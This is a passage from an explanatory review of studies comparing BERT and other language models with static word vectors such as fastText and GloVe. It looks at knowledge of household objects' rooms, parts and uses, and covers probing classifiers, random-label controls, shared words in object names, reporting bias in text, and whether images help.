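Some of the chosen sentences only hint at the relation. One describes a tour of a country arranged by the US Embassy in a city, which suggests that the city is the capital because embassies are usually in capitals. Such hints could help with everyday relations, which people seldom state outright. Wikipedia supplies only the sentence frames, so BERT has to judge a new pair without any text about that pair.

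For comparison, Bouraoui and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of news text. They tried a linear classifier on the vectors of each word pair, and a Gaussian model that learns the typical difference between the two vectors and what kinds of words come first and second in the pair.

For each relation, they held out a tenth of the right pairs for testing and added five wrong pairs for each right one: the right pair reversed, two with the wrong partner, one from another relation and one of random words. The table gives F1 scores in percent for relations similar to those between objects and their rooms, parts and uses. DiffVec and BATS are two standard collections of word pairs.

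| Relation | Static vectors | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Item and its location (DiffVec) | 28.1 | 54.2 |
| Place and associated item (DiffVec) | 44.9 | 69.0 |
| Place and activity (DiffVec) | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| Object and typical action (DiffVec) | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Instrument and intended action (DiffVec) | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| Part and whole (DiffVec) | 64.6 | 47.5 |
| Part and whole (BATS) | 52.3 | 58.2 |

The static scores for associated items, typical actions and the parts in BATS come from the linear classifier, and the other static scores come from the Gaussian model.

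BERT did better on places and uses, sometimes by a wide margin. Bouraoui and colleagues conclude that it captures more commonsense knowledge than static word vectors do, but they consider the two roughly equal on parts. BERT's lead on parts in BATS may be chance, because BATS has only 50 examples per relation, and a tenth of that is five. Static vectors did better on BATS's separate relations for members of a group and for substances.

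#### How good is an F1 score of 54?

F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are right, with recall, the share of right pairs that the model accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With five wrong pairs for each right one, a program that accepts every pair has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 28.6%. The static vectors scored 28.1% for item and location, which is no better.

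Suppose a model can distinguish words for household items from words for places, but can't match items to the places where they belong. It would reject the reversed pair, and usually the random pair and the one from another relation. But it would accept the right pair and both pairs with the wrong partner, giving it a precision of 1/3 and an F1 score of 50%.

BERT scores 54.2 for item and location, only a little above that, and 49.0 for typical actions, slightly below it. Much of its lead on these two relations could therefore come from recognising the right kinds of words. Its score of 69.0 for associated items is harder to explain this way. Bouraoui and colleagues don't break down the errors by type of wrong pair, so we can't tell how much each ability contributed.

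### Picking the nearest answer with fastText

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, separated two abilities. To complete "Paris is the capital of ___", a model has to identify the type of answer needed, a country (typing), and then choose the right country (ranking). They tested only ranking, by giving the models a list of possible answers for each relation, 151 on average.

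The test used about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations from the encyclopedic part of LAMA. BERT-Base filled the gap in one hand-written sentence per relation. For fastText, Dufter and colleagues chose the answer whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the subject's vector, without using any information about the relation. The harder facts in the last column exclude those that are easy to guess, such as that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian.

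| Method | Vocabulary | All facts | Harder facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| BERT-Base | 30,000 | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| fastText | 30,000 (BERT's own) | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3% | 25.0% |
| fastText | 500,000 | 39.9% | 31.8% |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2% | 33.4% |

FastText beat BERT only when it had a large vocabulary. A small vocabulary has no entry for most names, so the program splits them into pieces and averages the pieces' vectors, which captures the name's meaning poorly. When both used the same vocabulary, fastText's accuracy fell as the number of pieces in a name rose, while BERT's stayed about the same. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) similarly suggests that fastText beat BERT's lowest layers in a different test because fastText learns a vector for each word directly,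 while BERT has to compose the meaning from pieces.

A large vocabulary takes up space, because a million vectors of 300 numbers each contain 300 million numbers, nearly three times as many as BERT-Base has parameters. But training fastText took only about 0.3% as much energy as training BERT-Base. A large vocabulary probably matters less for household objects, because words like "kitchen" and "bed" are common enough to have their own entries in a small one.

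#### An answer without a question

FastText's result is surprising because the method doesn't distinguish between relations. For the question of which country borders Ukraine, it returned "Ukraine", because a word's vector is closest to itself. If the lists of possible birthplaces and places of death were the same, it would return the same city for a person's birthplace and place of death.

Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may work in much the same way, by picking an answer of the right type that is closely associated with the subject. That would explain the similar scores, but two methods can also be right equally often for different reasons. BERT and fastText made different mistakes. For example, BERT gave Boeing as the owner of the Eiffel Tower, where fastText correctly chose Paris, and fastText gave the actress Halle Berry's occupation as organist.

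BERT also relied more on common answers. On average, it used 85 of the 151 possible answers for a relation, compared with 119 for fastText. When Dufter and colleagues removed the facts that had their relation's most common answer, BERT's accuracy fell to 35.7% and fastText's rose to 42.5%.

However, the lists of possible answers spared the models from having to work out what type of answer was needed, which Dufter and colleagues point out is much harder with static vectors. They add that BERT may still be better at the whole task. Henlein and Mehler's test of rooms also gave the models a short list, which may be one reason static vectors did respectably there.

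### Why do the results differ?

One explanation is that BERT is better than static vectors at typing but not at ranking. Bouraoui and colleagues tested both, since three of the five wrong pairs they added for each right one usually had the wrong kind of word in at least one position. Dufter and colleagues tested only ranking. If the explanation is right, BERT should do better than static vectors in the first comparison and could well do worse in the second.

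This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT got F1 scores of around 90 for capitals and currencies in Bouraoui and colleagues' test. It could not have done that without information about which capital goes with which country.

#### Household objects or famous names

Perhaps BERT is better at everyday relations and static vectors are better at facts about people, places and companies. The scores for capitals and currencies count against this, since BERT beat static vectors on both. The sentences seem to matter more than the subject. Bouraoui and colleagues also tried short hand-written sentences such as "___ is found in the ___" for four relations:

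| Relation | Static vectors | BERT, hand-written sentence | BERT, sentences from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 78.1 | 51.4 | 89.5 |
| Currencies | 82.3 | 46.2 | 93.6 |
| Item and its location | 28.1 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| Concealment | 42.1 | 25.7 | 52.7 |

With the hand-written sentences, BERT scored clearly lower on three relations and was level on the fourth. Its score of 28.6 for item and location is exactly what a program that accepts every pair would get. Dufter and colleagues also used one hand-written sentence per relation, so better sentences might have put BERT ahead of fastText. But the comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the Wikipedia version combines 100 predictions, and some of the improvement may come from using many sentences instead of one.

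#### Fine-tuning

Bouraoui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, adjusting its weights for the task, but kept the static vectors fixed. Dufter and colleagues didn't fine-tune BERT. Analogy tests show how much fine-tuning can matter. A typical question is which pair of words is related in the same way as "word" and "language", and the right answer is "note" and "music".

Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV*, turned each possible answer into a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and had models choose the most probable one. With static vectors, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's and looked for the pair with the most similar difference. They didn't fine-tune any model, but they also tried different wordings and scoring methods and chose the best on a small set of questions. The table shows average accuracy on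 five collections of analogies:

| Model | Standard settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| GPT-2 | 53.2% | 66.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| fastText | 60.0% | – |
| Random guessing | 23.6% | – |

BERT did worse than fastText even with the best settings, while RoBERTa matched fastText at first and then did better. A result for BERT therefore doesn't necessarily hold for other BERT-style models.

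Fine-tuning makes a bigger difference. In *RelBERT*, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023) trained RoBERTa to give similar vectors to pairs of words that are related in the same way. They put each pair into a sentence such as "Today, I finally discovered the relation between [word 1] and [word 2]", followed by a gap for the relation. On 374 analogy questions, mostly from US college admission tests, RelBERT got 73% right. In the 2021 study, fastText got 49.7% on the same questions, and RoBERTa with standard settings got 49.6%.

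RelBERT was trained on only ten typical pairs for each of 79 detailed relations, too few to teach a model much about individual objects. It could recognise a relation even when the researchers had removed all examples of it from the training data. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge that RoBERTa already had. That is plausible, but fastText's score comes from subtracting one word's vector from the other's, without any training on relations, so the 23-point gap may overstate how much more RoBERTa knew.

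BERT can also outperform static vectors without fine-tuning when both are given to the same classifier. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) extracted one fixed vector per word from BERT-Base and compared these with fastText's. They trained a neural classifier to decide whether two words are synonyms, opposites, a specific and a more general term, a part and its whole, or unrelated. On 10,000 English pairs, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.66 with fastText and up to 0.72 with BERT. In German, it scored 0.60 with fastText and up to 0.68 with BERT.

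BERT's lead is modest, especially as random vectors scored 0.47 in English. Guessing among the five equally common answers would give about 0.20, so the classifier must have learned a lot just from recognising individual words. BERT's vectors also give the classifier more numbers to use, 768 compared with fastText's usual 300. The scores cover all the relations together, so they don't show whether BERT was ahead on parts.

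#### Unequal training text

BERT did better than word2vec in Bouraoui and colleagues' comparison even though the word2vec vectors were trained on about 30 times as much text, so the amount of text can't explain the result. The kind of text may have helped BERT. The word2vec vectors were trained on news articles, which rarely mention where people keep their knives, while BERT's training text included books.

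The amount of training text can't explain fastText's win either, because Dufter and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia alone, while BERT was trained on both Wikipedia and books. In Henlein and Mehler's study, however, GloVe's huge training text remains a plausible reason for its lead on parts.

More training text helps, but perhaps not much. Vulić and colleagues compared two Italian versions of BERT that had the same design but were trained on 13GB and 81GB of text. They tested how well the vectors of Italian words matched those of their English translations. The score rose from 0.548 with the smaller amount of text to 0.572 with the larger.

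#### Words without sentences

BERT learned from running text, but many of these tests give it single words or almost empty sentences. *Where's the Learning in Representation Learning for Compositional Semantics* (2022) argues that we have no reason to expect BERT to do well on such tests. But people can judge pairs of words without a sentence, and the tests often treat their judgements as the correct answers.

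Dufter and colleagues also tested BERT's vectors without context. They entered each name on its own, averaged the vectors for its pieces, and looked for the nearest answer, as they had with fastText. Accuracy was much lower than when BERT filled the gap in a sentence, whichever layer the vectors came from. They take this as a sign that BERT needs context to combine pieces of words into something meaningful.

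But Vulić and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.718 from words that BERT processed in isolation, almost the same as the 0.722 they got by averaging each word's vectors over several real sentences. So BERT's vectors for isolated words contain information about relations. The main difference may be that Vulić and colleagues trained a classifier, while Dufter and colleagues relied on cosine similarity.

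The cosine works badly with BERT partly because it is affected by differences that have nothing to do with a word's meaning. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, found that a word's vector noticeably reflects the position of its sentence in the input. Because the cosine counts every dimension, this makes some vectors look more or less similar than they should. A classifier can learn to ignore such differences.

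The choice of layer also matters. Vulić and colleagues, again using isolated words, compared the cosine between two words' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The average correlation was 0.56 with vectors from BERT's lower layers, but only 0.22 with vectors from the top six. Ethayarajh reduced each word's vectors from many sentences to a single vector. The resulting vectors from BERT's first layer beat GloVe and fastText on most standard tests.

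BERT's knowledge can improve static vectors. *How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* (2019) reports that fixed vectors extracted from BERT in simple ways don't necessarily beat traditional static vectors, but that using BERT's vectors while training static ones helps. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes a similar method that beat ordinary static vectors by a clear margin. The weaknesses of static vectors may therefore come partly from how they are trained, not only from having one vector per word.

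### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same text and ensure that fastText has its own vector for most of the test words. Both would use the same classifier, trained on the same examples of each relation. If BERT's weights can change while the classifier is trained, the static vectors should be able to change too. For BERT, researchers would also need to try several sentences and layers, and choose among them using words that don't appear in the final test.

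The choice of wrong answers is just as important. A test of rooms should include wrong pairs that still match an object with a room, such as a toaster and a bathroom. A test of parts should include reversed pairs and parts paired with the wrong whole. None of the test words should appear in the classifier's training data. The classifier should also be trained and tested in the same way on random vectors, to show how well it can do by itself.

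Vulić and colleagues met some of these conditions, and Cao and colleagues' 2026 study of relations between nouns met more. In that study, ModernBERT-Large was only slightly better than fastText on parts and wholes, while the much larger Llama 3.1 8B was clearly better. But the models' training texts differed, and the study didn't cover rooms or uses.

DiffVec includes places and uses, but Henlein and Mehler used neither it nor BATS because they considered both datasets only an unstructured subset of their own data. The experiments in which BERT did best therefore mostly used different words and methods from those in which static vectors did best.

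## Does a trained classifier show what the model knows?

The highest scores for rooms, parts and actions came from classifiers trained on correct answers. These scores alone don't show how much of the success comes from BERT and how much from that training.

There is a good argument for crediting BERT. In Henlein and Mehler's leave-one-out test, the classifier receives nothing about the object it has to place, say a frying pan, except the object's vector. If the vector had nothing to do with rooms, the classifier could only guess, and would be right about one time in five. Once training is over,

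$$I(\text{room};\ \text{guess}) \le I(\text{room};\ \text{vector})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The classifier can waste information in the vector, but it has no other source of information about the new object.

Good results on new objects therefore show that the vectors contain information that correlates with the room where an object belongs. For a frying pan, that information could be where people keep frying pans, its similarity to other pans, or just a word in its name.

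### Random labels

A classifier may also learn the task by itself, with little help from the vectors. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first trained classifiers on ELMo's vectors to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the classifier has to memorise each word's label. The difference between its accuracy on real and random labels is called its selectivity.

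| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate numbers | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate numbers | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network learned meaningless labels almost as well as part-of-speech labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. A much smaller network memorised less and was almost as accurate on the real labels.

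However, memorising helps only with words that appear in both training and testing. Most words in the grammar test did, but in a leave-one-out test the object being tested never appears in the training data. If we shuffled the room labels of Henlein and Mehler's 50 objects, their classifiers should do no better than chance. They might do slightly worse, because leaving out a "kitchen" object leaves nine others with that label and ten with each of the other four labels.

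*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports this pattern in a different task, with models that process images as well as text. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels fitted 99.1% of their training examples but got 24.5% right on new scenes, about what guessing would give (25%). Classifiers trained on the real labels got 99.8% right on new scenes.

A classifier could therefore easily have high selectivity on the room test without using any information about rooms as such. If it relied entirely on similarity between objects, it would still score at chance on random labels for single objects. So high selectivity is weaker evidence here than it is taken to be in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of models, which treats it as a sign that the vectors encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic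 Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best program for a control task has little to do with language, because it is a lookup table that returns the stored label for a known word and the most common label for any other.

Henlein and Mehler report no control with shuffled rooms, which would still be a useful check on their scores because distance correlation is above zero even for guesses. Running their whole procedure on shuffled rooms, including the search for the network's settings, would show what score to expect when there is no real pattern to learn.

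They also don't report results for an untrained model, which can be surprisingly accurate. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's basic word vectors but replaced the layers that take account of context with untrained ones. A linear classifier still labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Without this baseline, a reader might have credited the trained layers with nearly all of the accuracy.

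### Similar objects

A classifier trained on the fact that toothpaste belongs in the bathroom can place a toothbrush there just because the two vectors are similar, without having learned what it means for one thing to be inside another. Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, argue that such similarity inflated the results of Forbes and colleagues, whose BERT model judged objects' properties better than a human expert. One test question was whether people eat peaches in summer, and the training data included statements that people eat apples, bananas, oranges and pears in summer.

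Gajbhiye and colleagues divided the same data in three ways. In the original division, the test objects were new but the properties were not. In the second, the properties were new, so if "eaten in summer" was in the test, it did not appear in training for any object. In the third, both were new. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

| Method | New objects | New properties | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
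| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 30.7 | 25.2 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 75.3 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Copying from the nearest neighbour (word2vec) | 70.8 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Answering at random | 26.0 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| Always answering yes | 30.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

For each new object, the copying method finds the most similar training object and repeats its answers. It scored 70.8, above the human expert's 67 and not far below BERT. A high score on this test therefore doesn't require any knowledge of the properties beyond what the training data supplies.

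The drop to about chance level is harder to interpret. Gajbhiye and colleagues removed the shared properties rather than the similar objects, which changed the task as well as making it harder. With "eaten in summer" gone from the training data, BERT had to work out from the phrase alone which foods it applies to, and it had only 50 properties in total to learn this from. On a second collection, with 3,350 properties, BERT-Base's score fell from 51.8 to 34.1 when the properties were new, and to 22.4 when both the objects and the properties were new. Always answering yes would score 9.1 there, so BERT did transfer something to new objects and properties. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that BERT lacks the knowledge than the copying result is that similarity inflated the original scores.

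Henlein and Mehler's study includes a similar check, because one of their classifiers takes a vote among the five most similar training objects. In each cell, the first number is for this nearest-neighbour classifier and the second for the linear one:

| Model | Rooms | Parts | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| GPT-J | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
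| GloVe | 0.37 / 0.67 | 0.39 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.65 |

Overall similarity accounts for some of the scores but not all. A trained classifier can give more weight to whatever in the vectors distinguishes one room from another. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, found the same with word2vec. They first predicted whether something is found in kitchens from how close its vector was to the average vector of known kitchen things, which gave an F1 score of 0.56. A linear classifier scored 0.73 and a neural one 0.76. Unlike the similarity method, the classifiers could also tell that a unicycle and an ambulance have wheels but a sled doesn't.

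But a classifier can also rely on a shortcut. For "made of wood", similarity scored 0.14 and the classifiers about 0.85. Sommerauer and Fokkens suspect this is because many of the things not made of wood were animals and food, so the classifiers only had to distinguish these from other objects. The room test may have a similar problem. The office list includes a computer, a keyboard, a mouse, a pen, a stapler and a file, so a classifier could do well by recognising computer equipment and stationery.

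#### Would it help to supply both words?

Henlein and Mehler's classifiers receive the vector for "mattress" but not the one for "bed", so they can't compare the two. Even a classifier that receives both vectors can take a shortcut. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on pairs of static vectors, mostly to recognise when one word names a kind of another, as with "cat" and "animal".

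In four of five collections, a classifier given only the second word of each pair scored within five points of the best classifier given both. The classifiers had mainly learned that words like "animal" are typical category names. They accepted mismatched pairs, such as "banana" and "animal", about 93% as often as correct ones.

A linear classifier that receives the two vectors side by side can't do much better, because its score has the form

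$$a \cdot x + b \cdot y + c$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two words' vectors. One term depends on the first word and another on the second, but none depends on how they fit together. Levy and colleagues suggest that the problem extends to parts, such as a chair and its legs. The classifier that Cao and colleagues used with ModernBERT avoids it by multiplying the two vectors together through a matrix.

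### Names that give the answer away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found in *E-BERT* that the subject's name contained the answer in 12% of LAMA's encyclopedic questions, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". BERT-Base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% when they removed these questions, and to 20.2% when they also removed questions where a person's name was a strong hint. For example, BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

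The names of household objects can also include where they belong or what they are part of. "Kitchen island" contains the name of its room, and "toilet bowl" and "refrigerator compartment" contain the names of the larger objects. In a gap-filling test, a model could copy the answer from the name. A classifier can't do that, but the word "kitchen" still affects the vector for "kitchen island" and probably makes it more similar to the vectors for pots and stoves.

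Words that two objects share are a bigger problem in leave-one-out testing, because when the classifier is tested on one object, it has already learned where the other belongs. Of the 50 room objects, six share a whole word with another object from the same room: the toilet and toilet paper, the toothbrush and its holder, and the drying rack and spice rack. Shared words can also mislead the classifier, since the cutting board belongs in the kitchen and the cork board in the office. Even if names gave away the rooms of those six objects and the kitchen island, the classifier would still have to place the other 43. So names can't explain most of the success with rooms, although four of the seven objects are in the bathroom, where every model scored highest.

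Parts are much more exposed. Of the 93 parts, 42 share a whole word with another part of the same object:

| Object | Parts that share a word | BERT-Base, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 12 of 19 | 0.54 |
| Toilet | 12 of 20 | 0.45 |
| Door | 8 of 15 | 0.63 |
| Bed | 4 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Dishwasher | 4 of 17 | 0.28 |
| Mortise lock | 2 of 12 | 0.28 |

The refrigerator's parts include four kinds of compartment, and the toilet's include a filler tube, a refill tube and an overflow tube. BERT-Base did worst on the dishwasher and the lock, whose part names share the fewest words. Besides technical vocabulary, this lack of shared words may have lowered the two scores. Six objects are too few to tell, though, and other things mattered more for the bed. GloVe also did much better than BERT-Base on the lock, with the same part names.

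### Does similarity count as knowledge?

One reply to these objections is that linear classifiers also do well, and they are too simple to learn the answers on their own. Hewitt and Liang's results partly support this, since their linear classifier memorised much less than the large network. But with so few objects, even a linear classifier can memorise the answers. In a space of 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 49 points into any two groups unless the points line up in an unusual way, so the classifier could fit any assignment of objects to rooms.

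Being linear doesn't rule out reliance on similarity either. For a single boundary, such as kitchen against office, the linear classifier in Henlein and Mehler's study computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, (x_i \cdot x) + b$$

where $x$ is the new object's vector, $x_i$ is the vector of a training object, and $y_i$ is 1 for kitchen objects and −1 for office objects. Training sets the number $b$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which are never negative. The product $x_i \cdot x$ is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The classifier therefore adds up the new object's similarities to known kitchen objects and subtracts its similarities to known office objects, counting some training objects more than others.

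A better reply is that similarity may be part of knowing where something belongs. Someone who has never seen a milk frother might guess that it belongs in the kitchen because it resembles a whisk, and we would normally call that a sensible use of knowledge. Also, if BERT's vectors for "toothbrush" and "toothpaste" are alike because people write about using them together at the sink, the vectors contain information about the objects' place in a home.

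This reply works if we only want to know whether the room can be recovered from the vectors, but it works less well for the claim that the model represents where things are. Similar objects, such as a night stand and a TV stand, can belong in different rooms, while the bedroom list includes things as different as a hat and a headboard. A person can handle both cases by remembering where each thing goes, but a classifier that relies on similarity needs vectors in which objects from the same room are alike in some respect, even if they otherwise differ greatly.

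### A test that would decide

A better test would leave out whole types of object rather than single objects. A test on toothbrushes, for example, would exclude toothpaste, toothbrush holders and everything else to do with teeth from the training data. If the classifier still predicted "bathroom", it would have to rely on what a toothbrush has in common with towels, toilets and bathtubs. No test object should share a word, or a piece of a word, with any training object.

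The test also needs random labels, but for groups of similar objects instead of single ones. One might assign everything to do with teeth to the "office" and all pans to the "bedroom", then leave one object at a time out of training. A classifier that relies on similarity could still do well, because it could infer the toothbrush's false room from the toothpaste's. The gap between this score and the score with real rooms would show how much the vectors reveal about rooms beyond which objects are alike. The false rooms would need to be as varied as the real ones, or they would be too easy to learn.

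Finally, one would run the same classifiers on a version of BERT with random weights. This model has learned nothing about objects, but it still gives "toothbrush" the same starting vector on its own as in "toothbrush holder", so its score would show how well a classifier can do from the names alone. Both controls are necessary because accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as on the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially with an untrained model.

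No study of rooms, parts or uses seems to have combined all of this. For rooms, Housekeep tested new categories of object. *Leveraging Large (Visual) Language Models for Robot 3D Scene Understanding* left out single types of object. In another of its experiments, the classifier learned from descriptions that used 35 broad object labels and was tested on descriptions that used 201 more specific ones. It named 56.6% of the rooms correctly, but some of the test rooms were also in its training data, with different descriptions. For parts, Cao and colleagues used new words and a baseline of random vectors.

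*Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations* (2020) comes closer to the full design, but it concerns what objects look like. The researchers trained a small network to match language models' vectors with pictures of objects, then tested it on categories of object it had not seen in training. The network generalised well. When the researchers shuffled the pictures by category, so that each kind of object was paired with pictures of another kind, the network did no better than chance.

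## Does text leave out what everyone knows about objects?

Better tests would show more precisely what BERT has learned about rooms, parts and uses. But there is also a general argument that a model can't learn much about such things from text. It starts from counts like these, which Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, took from about a trillion words of web text:

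| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,844,000 |
| breathed | 725,000 |
| was late | 369,000 |
| was on time | 24,000 |
| my, your, his or her eye(s) | 18,455,000 |
| my, your, his or her spleen | 47,000 |

How often text mentions something can be a poor guide to how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme explain this reporting bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but they don't write about "a man with two legs" or "a yellow pencil".

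The argument is that if texts leave out obvious facts, models trained on those texts must lack these facts too, and what the models do learn must be skewed towards the unusual.

This claim is too strong. The 47,000 mentions of somebody's spleen are plenty for learning that people have spleens, although a program that treated the counts as proportions would estimate that hardly anyone has one. But BERT's training text was about 300 times smaller. At the same rate, it would contain only about 150 such mentions, and rarer things might not appear at all.

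### Which properties did BERT miss?

Da and Kasai (2019), in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, examined which properties of objects BERT captures. They used a collection in which 123 people had listed the properties of things such as zebras, wheels and wine. For each of 597 properties, they trained a linear classifier to decide which objects have it, leaving out one object at a time for testing. The table gives median F1 scores in percent:

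| Type of property | Example | GloVe | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | is a boat | 89.1 | 100 |
| Visual | is triangular | 46.2 | 83.3 |
| Other senses | is chewy | 49.0 | 80.0 |
| Function | does chop | 44.4 | 78.3 |
| Encyclopedic | does grow on trees | 38.9 | 76.2 |
| All | | 46.1 | 82.7 |

BERT got a perfect score on some properties of objects, including growing on trees, having a clasp and chopping. It did less well on being rigid, upright, wet or chewy and on having a strong smell. Da and Kasai suspect that people seldom write about some of these properties. But BERT also did less well on "is a toy", which they would have expected to be common in text.

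The medians don't fit the argument from reporting bias very well either. People supposedly leave out visual and other sensory properties, yet BERT did slightly better on these than on functions and encyclopedic facts. Forbes and colleagues found the opposite order in their own data, so the evidence is mixed.

Much of BERT's huge lead over GloVe probably comes from the experimental set-up. Da and Kasai gave BERT a whole sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", so it could process the object and the property together, which GloVe can't do. Even if the classifier also received GloVe's vector for "cotton", that vector would be the same for every object, and a linear classifier can't use a constant to tell objects apart.

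The answer key also has a reporting bias, because people leave out the obvious when they list properties. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, point out that a similar collection lists teeth as a property of tigers but not of cats. A classifier that correctly gives cats teeth would lose points under an answer key with gaps like this. They had GPT-4o check every combination of object and property for a list of objects about 3.4 times as long, and the number of objects listed as tasting good rose twelvefold, from 28 to 335.

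### Do models repair the bias or make it worse?

Reporting bias could also give models a distorted idea of what is normal. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, went back to murder and breathing to test this. From US statistics, they estimated how often people do various things, or have them happen to them, in a lifetime. They compared these frequencies with the scores that models give to the matching verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". The measure, KL divergence, is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

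| Source of the estimate | Distance from real frequencies |
|---|---|
| Phrase counts from web text | 2.94 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 3.08 |
| BERT-Large | 3.77 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 3.77 |

All three models were less accurate overall than the raw counts. They were more accurate for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate for thinking and breathing. They also exaggerated how often rare events such as dying happen. BERT-Large's two most probable verbs after "The person is" were "killed" and "married".

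Shwartz and Choi conclude that models overcome reporting bias to some extent, since they have learned trivial facts that no text stated, but that they also amplify the bias in their training text. The claim about amplification is less certain. The counts came from the web, while BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which, as Shwartz and Choi note, has many articles about dead people. BERT may reflect the bias of those sources rather than amplify it.

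A low probability for "breathing" also may not be a mistake. People write "The person is breathing" mainly when there was some doubt about it, so a model that has learned this pattern predicts text correctly when it gives the word a low probability. That probability is little evidence of what the model has learned about how often people breathe.

Colours are a simpler test, because most people agree on the usual colour of a banana. In the Wikipedia sentences that Shwartz and Choi collected, the most common colour for bananas was green. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that the models it tested were closer to such biased text than to people's perception of colour, and that on average they exaggerated the bias by 5% to 6%. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger text-only models came close to people's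 judgements of typical colours. So at least some of the distortion comes from the limits of smaller models, and the text contains enough information to correct it.

Henlein and Mehler's tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of distortion. They only compare a few ordinary rooms and actions with one another, so a model would not score lower for associating knives more with murder than with bread.

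### Do images help?

*Don't Just Listen, Use Your Imagination* (Lin and Parikh, 2015) describes much common sense as unwritten but "not unseen". For example, a model could learn from a photograph that a cyclist sits on top of the bicycle, even if nobody had written it down.

*Things not Written in Text* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2022) compared text-only models with models that had also learned from images. One task was to decide which of two things, such as a sofa and a mountain, is larger or taller. The other was to read about an action and choose whether the person is above, below, inside or beside the object. For example, someone who washes a car is beside it, while someone who drives it is inside.

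BERT, RoBERTa and VinVL (a model trained on images with text) filled gaps in sentences. The fourth model generates images from a description, so people judged from its pictures which object was larger or where the person was. If they couldn't recognise the objects, the picture counted as a random guess.

| Model | Size | Height | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 49.8% | 50.8% | 26.1% |
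| RoBERTa-Large | 54.1% | 50.8% | 31.0% |
| VinVL | 61.8% | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| Image generator | 72.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The text-only models did barely better than guessing. RoBERTa-Large also chose the same position for a person and an object in 64% of cases when the action changed, for example from washing a car to driving it. VinVL did so in 21%. When asked to compare two objects' sizes in both orders, RoBERTa-Large gave consistent answers only 37.5% of the time, often calling whichever object came first the larger one. A poor score may therefore come partly from trouble with comparisons and not only from not knowing objects' sizes.

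#### Pictures or captions?

Models that learn from images usually learn from their captions too, and captions differ from the text of novels or encyclopedias. In *Are Visual-Linguistic Models Commonsense Knowledge Bases?*, Yang and Silberer (2022) separated the effects of images and captions. They trained BERT-Base further on web captions alone and compared it with UNITER, which also starts from BERT-Base but learns from the captions together with their images.

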